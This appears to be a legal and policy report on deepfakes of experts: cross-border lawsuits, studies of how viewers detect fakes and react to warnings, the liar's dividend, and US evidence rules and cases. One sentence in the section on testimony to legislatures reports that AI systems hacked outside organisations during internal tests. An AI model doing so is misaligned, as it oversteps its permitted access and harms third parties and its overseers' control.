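The platform is easier to sue. YouTube, Facebook and TikTok have European subsidiaries in Ireland. Under the Court of Justice's *eDate Advertising* decision (2011), a person whose personality rights are violated online can sue an EU-based defendant in the country where she has the centre of her interests, which for Dr A is Germany. Hirschhausen could likewise bring his case in Frankfurt. A defamation claim against someone who lives outside the United Kingdom is harder to bring in England, because the 2013 Act requires the claimant to show that England is clearly the most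 appropriate place to sue.

A removal order may also apply only within the country that issued it. *Glawischnig-Piesczek* held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, but it left the decision to national judges, who must respect international law. In *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019), the Delhi High Court ordered platforms to remove defamatory videos worldwide if they were uploaded from India, but only to block access within India to those uploaded elsewhere. Under that ruling, which Facebook appealed, platforms would have to block the Texan's upload in India but could leave it online in other countries.

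Enforcing a German judgment against the maker himself is harder. The SPEECH Act, a US statute from 2010, stops American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. The Act defines defamation broadly enough to include similar claims over false speech, so it probably covers a German judgment based on an invented quotation. If the recantation did too little harm to Dr A's reputation to count as defamation in Texas, the maker can ignore the German award as long as he keeps his money in the United States. Dr A may still learn who the maker is, because US federal courts can order companies to hand over evidence for use in foreign proceedings.

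The original Dr A lives in the United States and testified to a legislature there. Once Denmark's bill became law, she could invoke it as a foreigner and might get the public version of Video 1 blocked for viewers in Denmark, but the American legislators about to vote on her testimony could still watch it.

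## What fake experts do to public trust

Denmark's bill would protect Dr A even if nobody believed a fake of her, while liability under English law mostly depends on whom the fake misled and what harm followed. Which approach makes more sense depends partly on how deepfakes affect viewers. A legislator who sees Video 1, the false recantation, may believe it, may think less of Dr A even after learning it is fake, or may begin to doubt recordings in general, including the genuine one of her testimony. Researchers have tested all of these effects, though mostly with politicians and invented characters.

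### Whether viewers can spot a fake scientist

*Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* (Doss, Mondschein and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to Dr A's case. The researchers made fakes of four people known for their views on climate change, each arguing the opposite of what they really think. Two were scientists: Timothy Gallaudet, an oceanographer and former acting head of the US ocean and weather agency, and Richard Lindzen, a retired MIT meteorologist and climate sceptic. The others were young activists, Greta Thunberg and her opponent Naomi Seibt.

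The participants included nationally representative American samples of 761 adults, 740 school principals and 642 teachers, along with 805 middle-school pupils and 87 Carnegie Mellon University students. Each person watched one 10- to 15-second clip of each speaker, chosen at random to be real or fake. Adults recognised 46% of the fakes, 11 percentage points below their score on real clips. The Carnegie Mellon students, many of whom probably knew more about AI, recognised 80% of the fakes. In each of the five groups, 27% to 50% of answers were wrong or "cannot tell".

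Adults had the most trouble with Lindzen and were 39 points less likely to judge his fake clip correctly than his real one. Doss and colleagues could not explain why some speakers were harder to judge than others, but perhaps few adults knew Lindzen's views well enough to notice that the fake reversed them. Principals who relied on what they knew of a speaker's views did better on both real and fake clips. A legislator who had heard Dr A's testimony might have the same advantage over one who had missed it.

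These fakes used older technology, and viewers who examined faces and picture quality caught more of them. Newer models have removed many of those flaws. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, mixed 18 real clips with 18 from three newer generators, including Google's Veo 3. Untrained viewers were right 60% of the time, while guessing would yield about 50%. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a much larger test, with three judgments on each of 17,850 videos. Reviewers recognised an average of 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones. They also mistook real videos for generated ones in 22.8% of judgments.

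Neither of the newer tests covered well-known experts speaking to camera, so it is unclear how far their numbers apply to Dr A. A familiar face might help viewers notice that something is wrong, or make them less careful. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used AI videos on health, the environment and entertainment, links overconfidence in spotting fakes to a greater intention to share videos.

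### Viewers who know that the video is fake

The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure, and an American court would probably protect Video 2 because it is labeled. Both approaches are based on the assumption that people will disregard a video they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this assumption in three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

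In the first two, Americans watched a deepfake of an invented local official, apparently filmed in secret, admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, people in Britain watched an invented vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or nothing. A control group in the first two experiments saw a version in which background noise covered the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky then counted how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason:

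| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | not tested | not tested | 53% | 12% |
| 2 (275 people) | 86% | 62% | 47% | 10% |
| 3 (223 people) | 88% | not tested | 56% | not tested |

A specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of those who read one still relied on the fake video. Some may not have believed the warning. But even among viewers who said they knew the video was a deepfake, between 45% and 54% still used it to find the person guilty.

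This result is harder to interpret because the characters were invented. People watching a film will call a character guilty of murder while knowing that no murder took place, and some participants may have answered in the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. A legislator deciding how to vote has more reason than a participant to ask what really happened.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) deals more closely with the problem of a trusted professional. It reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. In the second, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. A control group read about the accident but saw no video.

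The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt more when the witness was a respected doctor, which is mildly encouraging for experts. But warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than the control group did. Even combined with the unflattering introduction, the warning removed only about half of the fake's effect. Participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds, much longer than most people would spend on a small label in a feed.

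The videos in these experiments were serious confessions and accusations, with nothing to suggest a joke, so the results don't show that labelled satire misleads people. They are a better guide to what happens when a platform adds a warning to Video 1. The warning would probably help Dr A, but some legislators might still partly believe that she had changed her mind.

### Damage to the real person

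A fake can hurt someone's reputation even when viewers find it unconvincing. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 people a false message from a politician as a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video in a false context. Viewers did not find the material very credible, but it still gave them false beliefs and worsened their opinion of the politician. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, people who had read the warning also rated the official less suitable for public office than the control group did.

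Deepfakes can damage a politician's reputation beyond the first viewing. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which participants answered three rounds of questions. Support for the targeted politicians fell even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully restore it (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). The researchers collected the data in 2021, when deepfakes were less realistic than they are now.

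Fact-checks worked better in an experiment with 2,085 participants. Fake videos of a scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation, but a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. It made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or simpler editing. A quick, detailed denial from Dr A therefore seems worthwhile, though it may not undo all the harm.

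Researchers know much less about trust in scientists and doctors. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a viewpoint article from August 2026, proposes that people will trust a deepfake of a recognised clinician more than an anonymous AI avatar or a text making the same claim, and that repeated exposure to such fakes will erode trust in real clinicians and health institutions, especially among people who already distrust institutions. Both ideas are plausible, but the article offers them as hypotheses to test. A patient who bought a useless supplement because of a fake Maurice Sholas might blame the seller, Sholas or doctors in general, and existing experiments don't show which.

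### Doubting recordings in general

The philosopher Regina Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop". People are less likely to lie about what happened if a recording could expose them, and a recording can settle the matter if they do. If viewers stop trusting recordings, Dr A loses her best evidence against Video 1.

An early test of this worry came from Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in 2020. They showed 2,005 people in Britain a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw the full video, which ends by revealing that the comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice, and the rest saw one of two short cuts without the reveal. The cuts did not make people more likely to believe that Obama had insulted Trump, and about 15% to 17% of each group believed it. But 35% and 37% of the two groups who saw the cuts said they didn't know, compared with 27.5%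 of those who saw the full video.

Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may do more to create uncertainty than to deceive. People who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media, but the deepfakes' effect on trust was tiny, about 0.015 of a step on a four-step scale, and appeared only indirectly, through uncertainty. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that saw no deepfake.

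More recent evidence suggests that people have become warier of real recordings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which players listen to a clip and decide whether the voice is real. In the new round, 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments. Accuracy on fake voices hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, even though the technology had improved. Accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so the new players called more than a third of the real clips fake.

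That fall may overstate the change in everyday life. The players had chosen a game about spotting fakes, so they had reason to be suspicious, and different people played in each round. The new round also drew its real clips from a different mix of sources, some of which may have sounded less natural. Still, the result fits what Clark and Lewandowsky found with video. When people saw a *real* confession after a general reminder that deepfakes exist, belief in the official's guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. The reminder made people rely on the video less, though it did not make them significantly more likely to call it a deepfake.

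Some of this doubt is reasonable. Hany Farid, who analyses deepfakes, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) that half of the content people widely view online is fake. If he is even roughly right, a viewer who trusts every clip will often be fooled. Viewers need to doubt fakes more than genuine recordings, and they may be able to learn to do so. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of short lesson on 1,200 Americans, including examples of common flaws and practice with feedback. The lessons improved participants' ability to tell real from fake by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real pictures. But the lessons dealt with still images, and instruction about visible flaws will go out of date as the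 flaws disappear.

### The liar's dividend

When people generally doubt whether recordings are real, someone who really said something embarrassing on a recording can dismiss it as a fake and keep some of the support he would otherwise lose. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on how people react when politicians deny true stories. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. In most of the experiments, the comparison group read no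 reply.

Both replies raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal in text. In the two experiments that also tested video, the increase among these readers was 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect in this kind of research. In one of those experiments, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

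Video was much harder to deny. The reply about uncertainty brought no significant benefit in either experiment when people had watched the politician say the words. Blaming opponents failed in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had heard more about deepfakes by then, or that the recent midterm elections had made them more partisan. They also point out that a politician denying a text only had to say the story was untrue, while one denying a video claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, which may have sounded less likely.

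Both experiments came before most people had seen a convincing AI video, so video may offer less protection now. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

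This result does not directly contradict the earlier one, because Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, not with silence. An apology admits the fault, which may have lowered the politician's ratings. Only about a sixth of the lie's advantage came from participants believing the video was fake. Still, the experiment shows that a politician caught on video in early 2024 could do better by lying than by apologising, at least with viewers who had never heard of them.

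Neither team found that falsely claiming something was fake directly reduced trust in the media. People seem able to give one politician the benefit of the doubt without losing trust in the news as a whole, at least after a single lie.

For Dr A, the greater danger is that somebody else calls her genuine testimony a fake. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which Clark and Lewandowsky falsely warned some viewers that a real video of a confession was a deepfake. In their second experiment, 66% of viewers who received the false warning relied on the confession, compared with 90% of those who received no warning. In the third, the figures were 79% and 83%, too small a difference to mean much. Outside the laboratory, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the conflict in Sudan, where people have rejected genuine material as fake. An official recording on a legislature's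 own website would be harder to dismiss than a clip from a war zone, but only for people who look it up.

### The sceptical view

Sceptics argue that deepfakes have changed few minds so far. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of the evidence, notes an abundance of written speculation about the harm deepfakes could do. People have long been able to lie in text, so the relevant question is how much a realistic video adds.

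Synthetic video or audio may not add much to the effect of false text. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, found that political video persuaded people only slightly more than the same kind of message in text. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes a direct test in which 443 participants encountered invented political scandals as homemade deepfakes, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced people's stated willingness to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. Schiff and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that false news makes up only a small part of what most people read and watch.

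This evidence makes it unlikely that one fake of Dr A would turn public opinion on AI safety, but it is less reassuring about a fake aimed at a few people at the right moment. A fake with an average effect close to zero in a national sample could still matter in a committee split seven to six. It is also unsettled whether fake videos are more persuasive than text, since the 2,085-person experiment on invented scandals found that fake videos damaged the politician but text alone did not. Even if a deepfake is no more persuasive than an article, it could still do harm if it is quicker to make or reaches people who would never read one.

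Fraud is a clearer case. People bought supplements because of fake doctors and lost money to the false Indian welfare advertisements. A seller needs only a small fraction of viewers to believe him, so a video that most people see through can still make a profit.

### What nobody has measured

Few of these experiments involve real scientists, and none tests a dispute over technology policy. That matters because most voters already have an opinion of a well-known politician and can use party loyalty to decide what to believe. They can't do that with a computer scientist they have never heard of. Dr A may therefore be easier to impersonate than a senator, though a fake of her would interest fewer people.

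Most participants also saw a single fake and answered questions a few minutes later. The fake Jimmy Kimmel and John Mearsheimer channels posted new videos for weeks or months, and their subscribers may have watched dozens. Doss and colleagues found that people got worse at telling real from fake as they saw more clips, but that was within one short survey. Even the three-round experiments in the United States and the Netherlands lasted only about a week.

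The studies mostly rely on people's own reports of whether they trust the media, would vote for someone or intend to share a clip, and these answers have no consequences for the people giving them. A better test for Dr A's purposes would be to show legislative staff several fakes of scientists over a few months, then give them a genuine recording of testimony and see whether they used it in a briefing. Researchers would need the scientists' consent and would have to correct the false impressions afterwards, which may be one reason why so many researchers invent the people in their fakes.

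### A wrong that needs no deceived viewer

All of these experiments test for an effect on the audience. Kirkpatrick argues that a fake can wrong the person it shows even if it has no effect on anyone, and he compares a harmless deepfake to a harmless trespass. He also compares it to a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50, but before A can pay, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature and writes himself a cheque for £50. B receives only what he is owed, but he has still wronged A, because making the payment was up to A.

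The same reasoning applies to an accurate deepfake. If an admirer of Dr A generates a video of her repeating, word for word, what she told the legislature, viewers learn nothing false about her opinions, and her reputation may even improve. On Kirkpatrick's view, the admirer has still wronged her, because he used her face and voice to produce a performance she did not give.

Other philosophers explain the wrong of deepfakes differently. Adrienne de Ruiter argues that people have a right to decide how digital images present them, and that a deepfake is a kind of plagiarism of the person. Story and Jenkins appeal to a right not to have others tamper with one's social identity. Kirkpatrick thinks these accounts explain what is wrong with fakes that circulate and misrepresent someone, but not with fakes that stay private or are accurate.

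His argument also applies to labels. If the wrong is taking over someone's voice, a label that says "made with AI" does not put it right, just as admitting to a forgery does not excuse it. The NO FAKES Act follows similar logic in not allowing makers to use labelling as a defence. This objection to labels would hold even if an experiment found a warning that worked perfectly.

Satire is a difficult case for Kirkpatrick, who allows artists to depict people without permission because a drawing interprets its subject and does not use the person's own features to manufacture a performance. On this view, a cartoonist may put foolish words in Dr A's mouth, but the maker of Video 2 does her some wrong by using a realistic copy, however clearly he labels it. The video's maker could reply that he and the cartoonist both invent the words, that both audiences know this, and that the realistic version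 is funnier. Kirkpatrick's claim is about morality, and the wrong might be small enough for the value of mockery to outweigh it.

If an American legislature turned his argument into law, the state would also have to persuade judges that, after *Alvarez*, losing control of one's own voice counts as an injury in itself, even when every viewer knows the video is fake.

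## Expert testimony in court when recordings can be faked

People in the experiments on deepfakes usually had a few minutes to decide whether a recording was real, and they had nobody to ask. In a lawsuit, both sides can question witnesses under oath, demand the original file and hire specialists, and the judge can keep a recording from the jury. Suppose Dr A appears as an expert for a family suing the company whose AI system she called unsafe, and the company's lawyers want to show the jury Video 1, her faked recantation. The rules that determine whether they can took effect in 1975, when few people could have forged such a video.

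### How a recording gets into evidence

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied, requires a party offering an item, such as a recording, to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. If so, the jury decides whether it is.

That is a low threshold. Someone who saw the event can testify that the video shows it accurately. For a voice, the opinion of anyone who has heard the person speak is enough. The company could therefore call a former colleague of Dr A who sincerely recognises her voice on the recording, and a clone good enough to fool the colleague would satisfy the rule. Dr A could swear that she never said the words, and the jury would choose whom to believe.

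Circumstantial details can also be enough to authenticate a recording. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes how the Iowa Supreme Court applied Iowa's version of the rule in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, but she recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered nothing to suggest that this video was one, and the court upheld the conviction. A forger with the right photographs could now copy a room and a tattoo, so such details will probably count for less in future.

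Judges screen expert witnesses much more strictly. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that her testimony more likely than not will help the jury and rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods applied reliably. Rule-makers added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text in 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

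Under these two rules, the judge would examine Dr A's methods closely before letting her give her opinion in person, but might ask very little about a video in which she appears to abandon it.

### Elon Musk's recorded statements in Huang v. Tesla

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier with its Autopilot software on. His family sued Tesla in a California court, relying partly on recordings of Elon Musk, including a 2016 interview in which he said that Tesla's cars could already drive themselves more safely than a person. The family asked Tesla to admit that the recording was genuine, a routine request that saves both sides from proving undisputed facts. Tesla refused. Its lawyers said that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was often the subject of deepfakes.

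In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument deeply troubling. She said that accepting it would let famous people say what they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". In a tentative ruling, she ordered Musk to answer questions under oath, for up to three hours, about whether he had made the statements. Tesla settled with the family a year later, just before the trial.

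Tesla was trying to benefit from the liar's dividend. In the experiments on this effect, a politician could deny a story and nobody could question him further. Pennypacker, however, could make Musk confirm the statements, deny them or claim not to remember, and Musk would risk prosecution for perjury if he lied.

Her ruling concerned what Tesla had to disclose before trial, so it did not settle how much proof a court needs that a recording is real. Mitchell, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal blog, calls the results of the few cases so far "staggeringly inconsistent".

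### The fake witness in Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, submitted a fake video as evidence in a housing lawsuit against the property company Cushman & Wakefield in Alameda County, California. The video showed a woman who appeared to testify in their favour. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was flat and disjointed, that her face was blurred and emotionless, and that she twitched and repeated the same expressions every few seconds. The judge could also compare the video with another exhibit that showed the real woman.

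Kolakowski concluded that the plaintiffs had presented AI-generated material as real testimony. On 9 September 2025 she imposed terminating sanctions, ending their case as a punishment. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had only suspected, not proved, that the video was fake. She refused in November.

The punishment should discourage others, since someone who forges a witness can lose a claim that might have succeeded on honest evidence. But Kolakowski caught the fake by looking at it. A forgery made with a newer tool might have fooled her, at least until the other side questioned the woman it impersonated.

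### Jeff Hancock's excluded declaration

Jeff Hancock is a Stanford professor who studies how people use technology to deceive each other. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, hired him as an expert in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the challenge to the state's election deepfake law. In a declaration signed under penalty of perjury, Hancock argued that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. He cited two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

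The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered invented references in Hancock's declaration, and Hancock then admitted that he had used ChatGPT while drafting and had failed to notice them. Ellison asked to replace the declaration with a corrected one, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the plaintiffs. In The Verge's *Minnesota's anti-deepfake law is embroiled in AI drama* (2024), Frank Bednarz, one of the institute's lawyers, said that Ellison's decision not to retract the original seemed problematic, given lawyers' ethical duties to the court.

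On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole declaration and refused to accept the corrected version. She wrote that Hancock's swearing to the accuracy of a document he had not checked "shatters his credibility with this Court". She had no good reason to trust the rest of the declaration if its citations were invented. She did not object to his using AI for research. She also held that Ellison had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what he filed, and suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their experts whether they used AI.

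Provinzino excluded Hancock's testimony without deciding whether he was right about deepfakes. Minnesota still defeated the motion to block its law, which she denied the same day for other reasons.

Hancock made the mistake even though he knew far more than most witnesses about how AI can mislead people. His opponents could find the error by looking up the articles. An expert's opinion that the pixels in a video show signs of manipulation is much harder to check, and courts will need more such opinions as fakes improve. A real mistake like Hancock's could also hurt Dr A more in court than Video 1 does, because she could not say that someone else had made it.

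### Draft Rule 901(c) on suspected fakes

Since 2023 the Advisory Committee has considered adding a new part to Rule 901 for suspected AI fakes. Its reporter, the Fordham law professor Daniel Capra, circulated the current draft on 15 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes how Rule 901(c) would work in two steps:

1. The party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, must present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Simply calling the item a fake would not be enough.
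2. If that party succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the judge excludes it.

The second step would change the law more than the first. The judge would have to decide for herself whether the recording is real. Capra warns in his draft note that a witness who recognises the event will not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool a witness. If the judge admits the recording, the other side can still argue to the jury that it is fake. A party planning to call an item fake would normally have to give notice before trial.

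Capra has proposed a list of facts that could satisfy the first step. They include missing or odd metadata (stored information about when and how the file was made), inconsistent timestamps, the lack of an original file, gaps in the record of who held the recording, and independent evidence that contradicts it.

Dr A could probably satisfy the first step by swearing that she never recanted and showing that the company had no original file. The company would then need evidence of where the recording came from, and testimony from the colleague who recognised her voice would no longer be enough. If she sued the maker of Video 1 for defamation, the draft rule would not stop her from offering the video as evidence, because it exempts a party who offers a deepfake to prove that it is fake.

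The same rule could harm people with genuine recordings. Messaging apps often strip metadata, and many people throw away old phones. A tenant who filmed her landlord's threats and kept only the copy she sent to a friend might match several items on Capra's list. Brinsa worries that courts will rely on a file's history and that this history usually belongs to someone else, often a company.

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, has proposed a different Rule 901(c). Delfino (2025) argues that witnesses and metadata may not be enough to expose an AI fake. She has called for judges, rather than juries, to decide whether evidence is authentic, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Capra's draft would give judges that decision only after a party has produced some evidence of a fake.

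### Draft Rule 707 on the output of AI systems

Proposed Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as the output of a facial recognition program. An expert who relies on such a program has to satisfy Rule 702. But if a party instead calls an employee who only ran the program, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies. The Advisory Committee wants to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702's reliability test this way.

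The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The revised text covers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The party offering the output must show that it will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that were reliably applied. This ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system works, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof. The other side must also get reasonable notice.

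The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) accepts that a party may be unable to explain a machine's reasoning but could instead show how its makers trained it and that it has a low error rate.

Rule 707 could apply to software that detects deepfakes, though it would not screen out deepfakes themselves. If Dr A's lawyers ran Video 1 through a detection program and offered only the printed result, they would ordinarily need an expert to explain it.

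| Rule | What it covers | What the party offering the evidence must show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | Exhibits generally | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine | In force |
| 702 | Expert witnesses | That the opinion is more likely than not reliable | In force |
| 901(c) | Items that an opponent has shown may be AI fakes | That the item is more likely than not genuine | Working draft |
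| 707 | AI output offered without an expert | That the output is reliable, ordinarily through an expert | Revised draft, under study |

Neither draft will become law soon. After the committee approves a rule, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, and then the Supreme Court must approve it before the Court submits it to Congress. Purdue Global Law School calculated that Rule 707 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest if the committee approved it in May 2026, but the committee decided to study it further instead.

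### OpenAI, Meta and the shortage of cases

The committee opened its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. She said each company has its own watermarking system, with no universal one, and that watermarks will improve but not become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from real media, and that producing such output now takes little time or money.

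Both of them work on labelling AI content, so they have little reason to exaggerate how badly labels work. But AI companies may also benefit if courts stop expecting them to provide a reliable detector. Anderson is making a prediction, though attempts to build detection tools for courts suggest why she might be right. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) describes a free tool from a Canadian team co-led by Maura Grossman. The tool combines several detection algorithms that vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Grossman has tried it twice on real cases, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

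If Norder is right about human viewers, the problem extends to Rule 901. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) that the rules are based on the assumption that judges and jurors can tell real from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they can't.

The main argument for leaving the rules alone is that hardly any cases have appeared. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and only 15 of the 931 who answered said that a party had ever challenged a recording or photograph in their court as a deepfake. Most of those 15 had seen it happen once. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), Thomas Allman, a lawyer, noted that Capra had found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered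 as evidence. *Mendones* is only loosely an exception, because a state trial judge's order does not normally appear in the published law reports.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools to deal with deepfakes and still thought so in June 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026). The survey partly supports her. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that most federal judges would want more than a bare claim that something is a deepfake. The Iowa court reached the same result under its existing rule. Judges already seem to be applying the first step of Rule 901(c).

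But a survey of challenges can't count the fakes that nobody noticed. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audio or video that helped get a person indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication was revealed in court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. As Brinsa emphasises, nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to criminal charges before anyone questions it. The survey also left out state courts, and a Virginia judge has described family cases as a hotbed of fabricated images.

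As a compromise in 2025, the committee kept draft Rule 901(c) on its agenda without publishing it, so that it would have a text ready if deepfakes became common, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. A ready text saves drafting time, but publication, comment and approval can still take more than two years. The committee could shorten that delay by inviting comments on the draft now, as it did with Rule 707, without committing to adopt the rule.

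Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reports that Jesse Furman, the New York judge who leads this work, disclosed an AI video of him that was posted on social media. It shows him as a maniacal Nazi who has sent a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican". Rule 901(c) would not apply because nobody has offered the video as evidence. Furman would also have trouble suing for defamation, since few reasonable viewers would take such a caricature as fact. His committee is concerned with fakes that look much more ordinary.

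### Testimony to a legislature

Dr A's original testimony has none of these protections, because the rules of evidence apply in court, while legislatures set their own procedures. A committee member can watch Video 1 on a phone and vote based on it even if no one has authenticated it. Dr A can't sue the member for playing it at the hearing, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in their legislative work, and most states protect their own legislators similarly.

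Legislatures sometimes require witnesses to swear an oath. In August 2026, after AI systems had hacked outside organisations during internal tests, House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent a letter asking for a hearing with technology leaders (Wright, 2026, *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*). An oath discourages the witness from lying, but it does not stop someone else from sending legislators a fake of that witness.

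If Dr A testified to Congress, federal prosecutors might be able to charge the stranger with obstructing an official proceeding. The Supreme Court narrowed that crime in *Fischer v. United States* (2024) but indicated that it can include creating false evidence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the stranger acted corruptly and had a particular proceeding in mind. That would be easier to prove if he sent the video to a committee during its hearings than if he circulated it before a final vote. If Dr A testified to a state legislature, prosecutors would have to rely on state law.

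Dr A's best protection is probably the official record. The rules of the House of Representatives require a "substantially verbatim" transcript of hearings, in which speakers may correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors. Many committees also publish video. Legislatures have mostly accepted cameras, but in June 2026 the federal judiciary opposed two bills to allow them in its courtrooms, citing deepfakes as a concern, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*. Closing hearings to cameras would hardly slow forgers, who can use other footage of most experts, and it would deprive witnesses of a recording that anyone can check.

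A hearing transcript proves only what an expert said at the hearing. If a video appears to show her changing her mind a week later, the transcript does not contradict it, so legislators have to ask her whether it is real.

Even a live conversation can be faked. In September 2024, Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him with politically loaded questions, and he ended the call. His staff checked with the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. A committee's staff could protect Dr A in a similar way by ringing her on the number she gave when she registered to testify. That takes a few minutes, so it would work even the night before a vote.
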